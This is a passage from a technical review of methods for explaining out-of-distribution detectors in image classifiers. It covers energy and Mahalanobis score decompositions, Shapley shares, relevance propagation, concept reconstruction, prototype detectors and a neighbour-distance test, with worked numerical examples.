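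Amir and colleagues prove that explaining a classifier f on only the inputs that a detector π marks as in-distribution is, in the worst case, at least as hard as explaining π over all inputs. This holds for a broad family of explanations, including the smallest sufficient reason and the smallest change that alters the label. They assume that the available detectors include a version of each detector with its decisions reversed, and that the available classifiers include ones that recognise exactly one input. Decision trees, linear classifiers and neural networks meet both conditions.

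The proof turns a question about the detector π into a question about a classifier f, restricted to inputs that a detector accepts. Suppose π accepts x, and we want to know which changes to x would make π reject it. Let f recognise only x, and use the opposite of π as the detector in the restricted question. Every change to x alters f's output, so we only need to find changes that the opposite detector accepts, which are the ones π rejects. A fast method for answering the restricted question would therefore also explain π quickly.

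The restriction can make the problem much harder to compute for simple classifiers. Without it, finding the smallest change to an input that changes a decision tree's label takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-complete if the detector is a neural network, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. For a linear classifier, the problem becomes NP-complete even if the detector is also linear.

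The theorem concerns explanations of a classifier and uses the detector only to mark which inputs count, so it doesn't prove that detectors are harder to explain than classifiers. If both are neural networks, restricting the inputs this way doesn't raise the complexity class, because explaining a neural network is already that hard. The results also describe the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to explain.

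Filtering doesn't help explain the detector itself either. Suppose we look for the smallest change to an image that removes its flag, and allow only images that the detector accepts. Every change that removes the flag passes this filter automatically, including noise that merely fools the detector. A second detector could filter out such changes, but it would make errors of its own.

### One score, many causes

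The right response to a flag depends on its cause. A blurred photograph may only need retaking, while a new species may call for a new class. Scores from different OOD sets overlap, which can hide the cause. To measure how much, Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network to predict which set an input came from, using only its score. They used five sets for CIFAR-10, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time if the sets were equally large.

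| Score | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, cause identified | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, cause identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.84 | 50% | 0.64 | 19% |
| Energy | 0.82 | 43% | 0.51 | 23% |
| All standard scores together | – | 71% | – | 34% |
| DISC | 0.83 | 71% | 0.74 | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis and energy scores were enough to identify the type of shift only about half the time or less. They carried some information about it, since adversarial and flipped images scored closer to in-distribution images than butterflies and digits did. The ImageNet results are weaker evidence that different shifts produce the same scores, because the two scores barely detected the shifts there.

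The best objection comes from the third row, where combining all the standard scores raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 71%, about the same as DISC, the method that Jaziri and colleagues propose. DISC adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and compares the results in several ways. Ordinary detectors therefore provided much of the information about the cause, but each score on its own had discarded some of it. On ImageNet, however, the combined scores did much worse than DISC.

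Using this information also requires labelled examples of each shift. When Jaziri and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 images by their combined scores without such labels, accuracy fell to 49%. A system trained on these five causes would have to attribute a shift with any other cause to one of the five.

### No known correct reason

When researchers know why a network made a decision, they can check whether an explanation identifies that reason. Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds, and could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when no animal was present, so a correct heatmap should mark the background. Heatmaps from the 15 explanation methods had visual similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 with a mask that weighted the background by its own attributions.

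A dataset of naturally occurring OOD images usually records only where each image came from, not which features raised its score. The feature that looks oddest to a person may have had little effect on the score.

Researchers can also test detectors on images that differ from the training data in a known, visible way. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on skin-lesion photographs that had no ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then tested detectors on photographs that contained ink or colour charts. They also recoloured the charts while preserving their texture, to separate the effect of colour from other differences between photographs.

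The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which looks more out of place. Anthony and colleagues found that changes in colour mostly moved the features along high-variance directions, to which the score gives little weight. A heatmap could correctly mark the ink in both cases without explaining why the detector treated the two colours so differently. Known artefacts can therefore be used to check the location of an explanation, but they don't by themselves reveal the full reason for the detector's decision.

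A heatmap can also be tested without knowing the true reason for the detector's decision. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accepts a heatmap for a detector of AI-generated images only if deleting the marked areas changes the detector's output more than deleting areas chosen by simple rules, such as random patches, the centre of the image or its edges. The same test could work for OOD detectors. Deleting any part of an image would disturb their scores, but the comparison with random patches should remove part of this effect. Passing the test would show that a region affects the score, but not what about the region matters.

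### Which difficulties are peculiar to detectors

The strongest reply to all this is that explanations of class labels have many of the same faults. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that they often reveal a misleading training signal if someone already suspects it, but struggle when nobody does. Energy is also as easy to differentiate as a logit. At T = 1, its gradient is

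∂E/∂x_i = −(p_1 ∂f_1/∂x_i + … + p_K ∂f_K/∂x_i)

Any method that uses gradients of logits can also be applied to energy, which is computed from the logits. But if the classifier gives "dolphin" a probability of 99%, the energy's gradient is nearly the negative of the dolphin logit's gradient, so its heatmap contains almost the same information as the one for the class label. It shows which pixels, if changed, would make the image more or less dolphin-like to the classifier. An operator still has to work out why the detector flagged the image.

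Three of the difficulties also apply to class labels, but to a lesser degree. A missing feature can decide a class label, for example when a classifier chooses "seal" because there is no dorsal fin, but there is usually some visible evidence for the chosen class too. A 95% probability for "dolphin" can also have many causes, but the class name narrows them down. The correct reasons are rarely known for either kind of decision, and this is a bigger problem for detectors because they are meant to catch inputs that nobody anticipated.

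Only detectors fitted solely to ID data lack a named alternative. For a detector trained with OOD examples, such as the fine-tuned energy score, the alternative is the collection those examples came from. That collection may poorly describe the inputs the detector later receives, but an explanation can still refer to it.

Artificial inputs make it harder to explain both class labels and detector decisions, but they cause an additional problem for detectors. Detectors are supposed to react to such inputs, so testing with them affects the score being measured. Detectors also present a problem when no artificial inputs are used. An image that a detector correctly flags is already outside the training distribution, so even a method that never alters the image has to explain how the network responds to unfamiliar input.

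## Dividing a score among feature directions and pixels

Energy and M are short formulas applied to a network's last layers, so we can divide either score exactly among logits or features without masking any part of the image. But there is more than one exact way to divide each score. Features also have no names, so a useful explanation has to connect the features to something visible.

### Energy follows the predicted class

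At T = 1, the derivative of −E with respect to logit k is the softmax probability p_k, so an energy heatmap is the average of the class logits' heatmaps, weighted by probability. For a confident prediction, it is nearly the same as the predicted class's heatmap. If "cat" and "truck" tie at 50%, it is the average of their two heatmaps.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't change this gradient either. Images with logits (10, 0, 0) and (4, −6, −6) have the same gradient but energies of about −10 and −4. A detector with a threshold between those energies accepts the first image and flags the second, and the gradient with respect to the logits doesn't help explain why.

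We can recover the level by dividing the energy itself. For every class, −E = f_k − log p_k. Averaging this over the classes with weights p_k gives

−E = p_1 f_1 + … + p_K f_K + H

where H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K) is the entropy of the probabilities. The logits are linear in the features, so feature j contributes z_j (p_1 w_1j + … + p_K w_Kj), and the biases add a constant. The entropy belongs to no single feature, but it is small for a confident prediction. With 1,000 classes and a top probability of 99%, it is at most 0.13.

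In the earlier dolphin example, the fin contributes about 6 and the grey skin 4 to a −E of 10. To explain the flag, we have to compare these numbers with those of accepted images. Suppose the average accepted dolphin photograph has a −E of 15, with 10 from the fin and 5 from the skin. The flagged image falls short by 4 on the fin and 1 on the skin, so the weak fin is the main reason for the flag. Yet a heatmap of the undivided score would mark the fin as the strongest evidence that the image is familiar. Dietterich and Guyer do the same subtraction for the maximum logit, and it requires only a stored average for each class.

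The gradient can also vanish where an explanation is most needed. In the earlier example with four points, energy flagged only (0, 0), which lies between the two classes. Both classes have probability ½ there, so the gradients of their logits, 3z₁ − 4.5 and −3z₁ − 4.5, cancel. Energy is at its maximum along z₁, and a gradient heatmap would be blank. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) describes the same problem for anomaly detectors in general. Comparing the point with a class mean still works, because z₁ contributes 9 to −E at the class mean and nothing at (0, 0).

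### Two exact divisions of M

The Mahalanobis score M already compares an image with a class mean, so it needs no separate reference. It is hard to divide because features are correlated. Multiplying out M produces a term for every pair of correlated features, and any division among features has to allocate each shared term between the two.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, assign them with a method from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players who produced it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is M. We start with every feature at its class mean, where M is 0, and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's share is the change in M when we switch it, averaged over all possible orders:

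φ_k = sum over all sets S without k of |S|! (D − |S| − 1)! / D! × (M(S ∪ {k}) − M(S))

M(S) is the distance when only the features in S have their actual values. The shares add up to M, two features with the same effect in every combination get equal shares, and a feature's share can't fall if its effect in every combination stays the same or grows. No other division of M(S) meets all three conditions.

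For most models, this calculation is slow because each feature has 2^(D−1) combinations to consider. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove that for M it reduces to

φ_k = (z_k − μ_k) × (entry k of Σ⁻¹(z − μ))

A detector already computes these products on the way to M, so the shares cost almost nothing.

Take two features, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. An image deviates from its class mean by 1 in one feature (A) and 0.5 in the other (B). Its M is 1.84, which we can divide exactly in at least two ways:

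| Division | Shares |
|---|---|
| By feature | A: 2.89; B: −1.05 |
| By eigenvector | A and B rising together: 0.59; A and B differing: 1.25 |

The negative share comes from the correlation. If only A has its actual value, M is 5.26, because a high A with an average B is very unusual. Switching B to its actual value then lowers M by 3.42. Switching B first instead raises M by 1.32. B's share is the average of these two changes, −1.05.

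When A is 1 above its mean, we expect B to be 0.9 above its own. At 0.9, M would be 1 and B's share would be 0. The actual value of 0.5 is too low and raises M to 1.84, but it lowers B's share to −1.05, so the negative share doesn't mean that B looks normal. The eigenvector division describes the problem better here because it gives the largest share to the direction in which A and B differ, where the training images have a variance of only 0.1.

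The proof that the Shapley division is unique takes the list of players as given, so it provides no reason to choose features over eigenvectors as the players. If the eigenvectors are the players, no correlated pairs remain and the Shapley shares are the eigenvector terms, so both divisions meet the same conditions. A single feature may be easier to interpret than an eigenvector, which usually mixes many filters, because the feature belongs to one filter and we can look up the images that activate it most.

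Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also consider replacing each missing feature with its expected value given the features already switched on, instead of with the class mean. In the example, this changes the shares to 1.30 for A and 0.55 for B. Under the Gaussian model, these shares are never negative because adding a feature can't reduce the distance. They decided against this version because it needs distributional assumptions or approximations and can require all 2^(D−1) combinations.

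They list another advantage of filling in the mean, that M(S) equals the distance computed from the features in S alone. This is true only if those features are uncorrelated with the rest. In the example, A alone is one standard deviation from its mean, a squared distance of 1, but filling in the mean for B gives 5.26.

A designer could avoid negative shares by dropping the covariance and using the ordinary squared distance, where each feature's share is its own squared deviation. The shares would still depend on which directions we choose. Leaving out the covariance made little difference in Kim and Yoon's comparison with unit-length features, so on such networks this simpler explanation would reduce detection performance very little.

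### When the nearest class changes

M also depends on which class is nearest, and a tiny change in the image can make a different class the nearest. Suppose one feature responds to wheels and another to fur. Trucks have a mean of (3, 0), cats have a mean of (0, 3), and the covariance is the identity matrix. A photograph of a teapot barely activates either feature. If its features are (0.1, 0), the nearest class is truck, M is 8.41, and the missing wheels account for all of it. Changing the features to (0, 0.1) leaves M at 8.41 but makes cat the nearest class, so the missing fur now accounts for the whole score.

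Both explanations are correct for the formula, but an operator who photographed the teapot twice could get two unrelated reasons for the same flag and score. Kauffmann and colleagues warn that any explanation that uses the nearest cluster as its reference can change abruptly like this.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that tests of whether explanations are stable often count a change in the model's output as a fault in the explanation. They propose comparing only inputs that are close together and have similar logits for the same predicted class. The teapot's explanation still fails such a test when we apply the idea to M, because the score doesn't change at all.

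### From features to pixels

The gradient of M with respect to the features is

∂M/∂z = 2Σ⁻¹(z − μ_c)

where c is the nearest class. In the two-feature example, this is 5.79 for A and −4.21 for B. The negative sign means that raising B would lower M, which is the information that B's negative share obscured. Multiplying each entry by the feature's deviation and halving the result gives the Shapley shares again. Integrated gradients gives the same shares if it uses the class mean as its reference. The mean has an M of 0, so it is a much better reference than a black image, but it exists only in feature space, and there may be no photograph with exactly those features.

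The chain rule carries the gradient back to the pixels:

∂M/∂x_i = sum over j of (∂M/∂z_j) × (∂z_j/∂x_i)

Lee and colleagues used the sign of this gradient to perturb images in their 2018 detector. The gradient shows which small pixel changes would raise or lower M, but not how much of the current score each pixel accounts for.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score itself among the pixels. It treats the score as the "relevance" of the output and passes this back one layer at a time. In the simplest version, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. If two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 9, they get 6 and 3. The total relevance stays roughly constant from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to roughly the original score.

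Like Grad-CAM, pixel gradients and relevance propagation fail to show missing features. If a ResNet's wheel filter outputs zero everywhere, its gradient with respect to every pixel is zero, and relevance propagation has no response to divide among the pixels. The absence of wheels can therefore account for the largest share of M and still not appear on the heatmap.

### Relevance for one-class models

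Kauffmann and colleagues adapted relevance propagation to one-class models, which learn from familiar examples alone and have no class labels. Their model, a one-class support vector machine, keeps some of the training examples u_j and gives each a weight α_j. With a Gaussian similarity function of width σ, an input is familiar if

g(x) = sum over j of α_j exp(−‖x − u_j‖² / (2σ²))

is large. They use o(x) = −log g(x) as the outlier score, and rewrite it as a network with two layers:

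h_j = ‖x − u_j‖² / (2σ²) − log α_j

o(x) = −log (sum over j of exp(−h_j))

The first layer computes distances, and the second computes a smooth minimum of them. The second layer has the same form as the energy, with h_j in place of −f_k. Relevance flows back first to the examples and then to the pixels. Example u_j gets the share p_j = exp(−h_j) / (sum of all exp(−h)), so the nearest examples get most of the relevance. Each example's relevance is then divided among the pixels in proportion to the squared difference between x and u_j at each pixel, except for a constant that may not belong to any pixel.

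The smooth minimum also reduces the jump in the teapot example. If we treat the two class means as the examples, with equal weights and σ = 1, the truck mean gets 57% of the relevance at (0.1, 0) and the cat mean gets 43%. At (0, 0.1) the percentages are reversed. The explanation changes only slightly between the two points, and at both it includes the missing wheels and the missing fur.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that decisions to accept an input and decisions to flag one need different kinds of explanation. A detector accepts an input that resembles any of the stored examples, so the best explanation is the example it matches. If the input resembles none of them, the detector flags it. When an input is far from all the data, how it differs from them is more useful to know than which example is nearest.

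They tested the method on 7 × 7 patches of CIFAR-10 images. The usual test deletes the most relevant pixels and measures how fast the score falls, but deleting pixels can make an image more unusual. So they removed each pixel from every distance calculation instead, which never increases the distances. For every similarity function they tried, relevance propagation found pixels that lowered the score faster than those found by gradients, the difference from the nearest stored example, the difference from an average example or an edge filter. This shows that the maps describe the model accurately, but not that a person can recognise what the maps mark.

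For a test with a known answer, they trained models on pictures with one kind of digit on the left and a blank area on the right. They then put an unfamiliar digit on the right, or on both sides. They compared their method with a single Gaussian with a separate variance for each pixel, which is M for one class without correlations. Both methods correctly marked the right side when only that side was wrong. When both sides were wrong, the Gaussian's explanation largely ignored the left. The left side had varied during training, so its deviations added little to the score, while any ink in the blank area added a lot.

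Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that a Gaussian with learned variances isn't a proper measure of outlierness, because it replaces the natural distance between images with its own. This criticism also applies to M, but it concerns the detector more than the explanation. If the Gaussian score hardly responds to the left side, an accurate explanation should show that. Feature space also has no obviously natural distance for the covariance to distort.

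Kauffmann and colleagues show with a text experiment that relevance can include missing features. They trained a model on neutral comments from an online discussion and applied it to personal attacks. Each input recorded only which words were present. Insults received relevance, but so did common words such as "the" and "to" that a comment lacked. In one sarcastic comment, "fantastic" received the most relevance, which they attribute to its rarity in neutral comments rather than to the model understanding irony. Missing words can be listed by name, but a missing filter response in an image has neither a name nor a location.

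Relevance maps can also expose detectors that give the right answer for the wrong reason. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared such maps with pixel-level annotations of the true anomalies. Every model in the study sometimes relied on the wrong pixels, each in its own way, and combining the models reduced the problem. The results depend on the detector and the images. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examined the D2Neighbors detector on photographs of industrial products and found that the maps fell largely on the actual defects.

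Another option is to build the heatmap into the detector. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network whose output is itself a heatmap of anomalies in the image. They report competitive detection, but the method requires training a new network, so it can't explain an existing classifier's M or energy.

### Why a skin detector misses black ink

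Anthony and colleagues tried to find out why M detects red ink on skin photographs so much better than black ink, a difference that no heatmap can explain. They changed the images, the training data and the features, so their study comes closer than most to finding the cause.

They tested 40 detectors in 3,795 settings, using classifiers of skin lesions, chest X-rays and industrial parts. For each classifier, they compared objects that resembled the region of interest in colour or brightness with objects that didn't. The average lesion is reddish brown, so red ink counts as similar, while green, purple and black ink count as dissimilar. M's AUROC was 0.77 for red ink and 0.64 for the three dissimilar colours together. This gap is smaller than the 31.5% gap between red and black ink.

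On the skin photographs, dissimilar colours lowered the AUROC of the 17 feature-based detectors by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The average drop was 1.5 points for the 13 confidence-based detectors, which use the network's output or penultimate layer. Plain energy was not among the 40 detectors, but ReAct and ASH, which alter the features before computing the energy, were, and their AUROC fell by 2.4 and 0.6 points.

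Some of these detectors already performed so poorly that they had little room to get worse. On photographs with colour charts, ReAct had an AUROC of 0.51, about chance, for both similar and dissimilar colours, while M reached 0.97 and 0.95 respectively. On dissimilar ink, however, the softmax baseline did better than M, with 0.69 compared with 0.64.

The ink result is a correlation, and photographs with red ink may also differ in other ways, such as the clinic or the type of lesion. Only 22 photographs had red ink alone, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.77 from 22 photographs has a standard error of about 0.06. Anthony and colleagues report very small confidence intervals, but these measure variation between 25 trained networks and don't include this uncertainty.

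Recolouring gives causal evidence, because it changes the colour of an object and leaves the rest of the photograph alone. Anthony and colleagues did this for the charts but not for the ink:

| Original chart colours | M, original | Recoloured to | M, recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, orange, yellow | 0.967 | Black | 0.938 |
| Green, blue, black, grey | 0.954 | Average lesion colour | 0.961 |

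Both changes are in the expected direction, so colour affects how well M detects the charts. But the effects are about 3 points and 0.7 points, far smaller than the 13-point gap for ink. The charts may be easy to detect whatever their colour, or the ink gap may also have other causes.

The effect of ink color also depends on the combination of network and layer. At some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. Anthony and colleagues computed M at many depths of the network and chose the best setting separately for each group of images, so the table may compare different layers.

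Their experiment with chest X-rays is stronger evidence that the training data cause the effect. They trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and tested M on X-rays with an added square covering 1% of the image. Changing the square from very bright to very dark lowered the AUROC by an average of 6.31%. They then darkened the hearts in the training images to a third of their brightness and trained new classifiers. M now detected dark squares better, and changing them from very dark to very bright lowered the AUROC by 4.28%. The squares were synthetic and they darkened only the hearts, so the hearts' appearance must have caused the reversal. Darker hearts change both what the network learns and which brightness levels are common, so they could have caused it in several ways.

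Anthony and colleagues split an early layer's features into directions, ordered by their variance on the training images. They then measured how well each direction separated photographs with similar-coloured ink from photographs with dissimilar ink. Directions with more variance tended to separate the two groups better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. From this, they suggest that M gives too little weight to differences in colour.

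This correlation doesn't establish that the high-variance directions cause the missed detections, so they also removed some of those directions. They used the colour-chart photographs to find the directions most sensitive to colour, deleted them from the features, and tested M on the ink photographs. The values are AUROCs.

| Directions removed | Similar ink | Dissimilar ink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.636 |
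| 2 | 0.772 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.758 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.594 |
| 20 | 0.482 | 0.470 |

Removing five directions almost closed the gap, even though they were found using a different kind of object. But the method needs OOD images with colour labels, and the number five appears to have been chosen using the same ink photographs on which the improvement was measured. Removing ten directions made M nearly useless. The projection also improved several other feature-based detectors but worsened one, XOOD-M, whose AUROC on similar ink fell from 0.81 to 0.69.

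Random colour changes during training were less effective. Mild changes raised M's AUROC to 0.86 on similar ink and 0.71 on dissimilar ink, but the gap between them remained. Stronger changes raised the AUROC on dissimilar ink to 0.75 but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

The removal experiment shows that the five directions affect M's performance, but it fits the proposed explanation poorly. If the directions are eigenvectors of the covariance that M uses, removing them deletes five terms from the sum. If the only problem were that these terms count for too little, deleting them should make detection slightly worse, but it raised the AUROC by 12 points. The terms were more likely adding noise or raising and lowering M for the wrong images. For example, unusual skin tones might give ordinary photographs high scores along these directions, or dissimilar ink might move the features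 closer to the class mean. Computing each eigenvector's contribution to M for ordinary photographs and for each ink colour could distinguish these possibilities.

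## Explanations by concepts, prototypes and counterfactuals

Anthony and colleagues could interpret the directions they removed because they had used colour labels to find them. Most directions in feature space have no such label. Choi and colleagues learn a small set of directions from the features themselves and check whether these contain the information a detector uses. They then describe each decision in terms of the concepts the image shows strongly or weakly.

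### Rebuilding the features from concepts

The method splits the classifier at a convolutional layer. The first part, φ, turns an image into a feature vector at each position, and the second part, h, turns these vectors into class probabilities. The columns of a matrix C are m concept vectors, each of length 1. There are three steps:

1. Project the features onto the concept vectors. The results, φ(x)C, are the concept scores, which measure how strongly each position shows each concept.
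2. Rebuild the features with a small neural network g that receives only the concept scores: φ̂(x) = g(φ(x)C).
3. Run h and the detector on the rebuilt features φ̂(x) instead of φ(x).

Choi and colleagues used 100 concepts to rebuild the features of Inception-V3, a convolutional network with 2,048 features at each position of the layer they chose. If the detector still separates ID from OOD images using the rebuilt features, the concepts contain enough information for its task. Otherwise, the detector was using information that the rebuilt features lack.

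Detection completeness measures how much of the detector's performance remains:

detection completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (AUROC with original features − 0.5)

The numerator uses the best possible g. Subtracting 0.5 removes the performance of random guessing, so completeness is 0 when the rebuilt features do no better than chance and 1 when they lose no AUROC. For example, if a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and the concepts have a completeness of 0.67, the AUROC with rebuilt features is about 0.80. Classification completeness has the same form, with accuracy in place of AUROC and 1/K in place of 0.5.

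Two detectors can have the same AUROC and still flag different images, so even a completeness of 1 doesn't guarantee that the rebuilt detector makes the same decisions. Choi and colleagues therefore also penalise differences between each image's original and rebuilt scores when they train the concepts.

Concept separability measures whether accepted and flagged images have visibly different concept scores. For each image and concept, they keep only the largest absolute score over all positions. If μ_in and μ_out are the average score vectors of the accepted and the flagged images, then

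separability = (μ_out − μ_in)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ_out − μ_in)

where S adds up the spread of both groups around their averages. Up to a constant factor, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two averages. The groups depend on what the detector decided, not on where the images came from, because the explanation has to cover its mistakes too.

Training the concepts and g maximises

classification log-likelihood + λ₁ × coherence − λ₂ × score error − λ₃ × feature error + λ₄ × separability

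The coherence term favours concepts whose best-matching image patches resemble each other and discourages duplicate concepts. An earlier method for explaining classifiers used only the first two terms. The other three make the rebuilt scores and features match the originals and separate accepted from flagged images.

### Fifty animal classes

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that distinguishes 50 animal classes with 92% accuracy. They took 30,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection as OOD examples for training the concepts, after removing images that contained any of the 50 animals. They explained five detectors: the maximum softmax probability, ODIN, a generalised version of ODIN, energy and M. The table gives the completeness values for energy and M with photographs of places as the OOD test set.

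| Terms used in training | Energy, classification | Energy, detection | M, classification | M, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier terms only | 0.977 | 0.671 | 0.990 | 0.715 |
| With score and feature errors | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.994 | 0.950 |
| With separability | 0.987 | 0.779 | 0.985 | 0.880 |
| All terms | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.992 | 0.961 |

When features are rebuilt from concepts learned for the classifier alone, the classifier keeps nearly all of its accuracy, but the energy score loses a third of its advantage over chance in detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A plausible reason is that an error in the rebuilt features can change the energy without changing the predicted label.

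Choi and colleagues conclude that concepts good enough for a classifier may not be good enough for its detector. But part of the gap may come from how g is trained. The definition calls for the best possible g, while their algorithm trains g together with the concepts, and the classifier terms don't require g to reproduce the features accurately. The same 100 directions might preserve more of the detector's performance if g were trained for that purpose.

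For the energy score, adding the separability term to the two error terms lowered detection completeness from 0.965 to 0.943 but raised the reported gain in separability over the classifier-only concepts from 127% to 184%. For the Mahalanobis score, the term improved both measures. The separability percentages are rough, since the paper lists a gain of 45% for the classifier-only concepts themselves, which should be zero by definition.

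### The collie and the horse

Choi and colleagues explain a decision by showing an image's concept scores next to the ID profile, which is the average of these scores over correctly accepted images of the predicted class. They rank the concepts by Shapley value, with detection completeness as the payoff.

For images that the network labelled "collie", the two most important concepts for the energy detector looked like furry dog skin and an oval dog face. Accepted images scored close to the profile on these concepts, while flagged images did not. The concepts learned for the classifier alone were more generic dog features, and their scores hardly differed between accepted and flagged images.

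One of the detector's errors shows how an operator might use concept scores. The detector accepted an image from the places collection because its score for furry dog skin was as high as a normal collie's. The image did contain such fur, so Choi and colleagues consider the mistake understandable. The benchmark's label may also have been too simple, since a photograph of a place can contain a dog.

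The other error was a photograph of a horse, one of the 50 known animals, which the network labelled "collie" and the detector flagged. Its concept scores matched neither the collie profile nor the horse profile, in which the main concepts were a round brown body and a brown oval face. Choi and colleagues suggest adding horses with black and white hair to the training data. By Averly and Chao's definition, the detector was right to flag the photograph because the network's label was wrong.

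### How far the concepts can be trusted

The method needs OOD images to learn the concepts, but they don't have to be collected separately. When Choi and colleagues replaced COCO with heavily altered copies of the training images, completeness for the energy score on the places collection was 0.940, compared with 0.943 with COCO. But all the test sets consisted of scenes or textures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the concepts could explain decisions about an unfamiliar animal, which would share fur, legs and a face with the known ones.

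The concepts are trained partly for separability, so the clear contrast between accepted and flagged images is partly a product of the method. The contrast shows that such concepts exist, but the detector could have used other information that is correlated with them. Giving separability more weight also made the concepts less coherent. Fewer image patches then match each concept closely, and Choi and colleagues warn that users could hardly tell what such a concept represents.

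It is also unclear how much g contributes to the completeness score. With 500 hidden units, g can combine the concept scores in complicated ways, so high completeness doesn't mean that each concept affects the detector in a simple way. Measuring completeness with 100 random directions would be a useful check. Another would be to change a flagged image's score for furry dog skin to the profile value, rebuild the features, and see whether the flag disappears. This would test whether the concept influences the decision or is only correlated with it.

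The concept names are also an interpretation. Training produces numbered vectors, and a person then looks at the patches that match vector 54 and names that vector "furry dog skin". Someone else might see brown colour or soft focus in the same patches.

Choi and colleagues did not run a user study, which they argue would be harder for a detector than for a classifier. To judge a classifier's explanation, people can guess which features should indicate a collie and compare their guess with the explanation. To judge a detector, people need an idea of the whole range of familiar images, which is difficult to convey or test with a few examples.

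### Detectors that explain their own scores

An alternative to explaining an existing detector is to build one whose score is easier to explain. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) compares how a network used its features on an input with how it typically uses them for the predicted class. *STOOD-X methodology* (Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) compares an image with its nearest training images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier) checks whether the properties detected in an image obey human-written rules.

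| Method | Decisions it explains | What it compares the image with | Source of the concept names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | An existing detector's | Average accepted image of the class | People, after training |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Its own | Typical use of features for the class | People, after training |
| Sevillano and colleagues | Its own | Nearest training images | People, after training |
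| Kirchheim and colleagues | Its own | Written rules | People, before training |

An operator who already uses M or energy can't use the last three methods to find out why that score was high. They can run one of these detectors on the same image, but it may not flag the image, or may flag it for a different reason.

### Prototypes of feature use

Dreyer and colleagues treat each filter in a layer as a concept and use layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much it contributed to the predicted class. This gives each image a vector ν of relevances. For each class, they fit a mixture of Gaussians to the vectors of the training images:

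p(ν) = sum over i of a_i × N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i)

where the weights a_i add up to 1. Each Gaussian represents one typical way in which the network recognises the class, and its mean μ_i is a prototype. Flamingos photographed from nearby and from far away can therefore have separate prototypes. The detector flags an image if log p(ν) is low for the predicted class.

The explanation is the difference ν − μ_i. In one example, the network labelled a photograph "flamingo" but relied more on water and less on red colour than it did for the prototype. The comparison includes the missing redness, which an ordinary heatmap couldn't mark. People can look at training images to see what the filter normally responds to.

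These differences don't divide the score exactly, because the likelihood also depends on the covariance Σ_i, which weights them as it does in the Mahalanobis score. Dreyer and colleagues note that one can include the covariance to identify unusual combinations of concepts. Including it brings back the problem of dividing a Mahalanobis distance among correlated features.

Using relevances instead of activations improved detection considerably. In one test, the outliers were animals of other classes from the same family, such as other cats. Prototypes based on relevance detected them with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.83 on three networks, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for the maximum activations. Relevance filters out features that the network computes but doesn't use for the class, which would otherwise add noise.

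On networks that classify 200 bird species, the prototype detector's average AUROC was 0.98 over four OOD sets, compared with 0.87 for energy and 0.81 for M. Much of its lead over energy came from an EfficientNet, where energy averaged only 0.71, but 0.96 on the other two networks. Energy was slightly better than the prototype detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, so the detector isn't better in general.

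In their most useful example, a network trained on ImageNet labelled a blurry photograph of a scene "Windsor tie", and the detector accepted it as in-distribution. Comparing the photograph with the tie prototype showed that a filter for blur was highly relevant to both, because many training photographs of ties had low resolution. The image was typical of how the network recognises ties, and the fault lay in what the network had learned.

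The same problem can make a normal-looking explanation misleading. For the class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a Chinese watermark that covered many training images. A new photograph with this watermark would match the prototype well. An operator has to inspect the prototypes before treating a close match as evidence that the network used sensible features.

### A statistical test on neighbours

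Sevillano and colleagues measure the distances from a new image to its 500 nearest training images in the predicted class, and from those training images to their own neighbours. If the new image is in a sparser region, its distances tend to be larger. They compare the two sets of distances with a Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which uses ranks and doesn't assume a particular distribution. A low p-value indicates that the image is OOD.

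A p-value is the probability of seeing distances at least this much larger if both sets came from the same distribution, not the likelihood that the image belongs to the training distribution, as they describe it. The usual calculation assumes independent observations, but 500 distances from the same image aren't independent. If an ordinary image lies slightly to one side of its class, most of its distances may be larger, and the test will count them as 500 independent pieces of evidence. The p-value can still rank images, but an operator shouldn't read a value of 2% as a 2% chance that the image is familiar.

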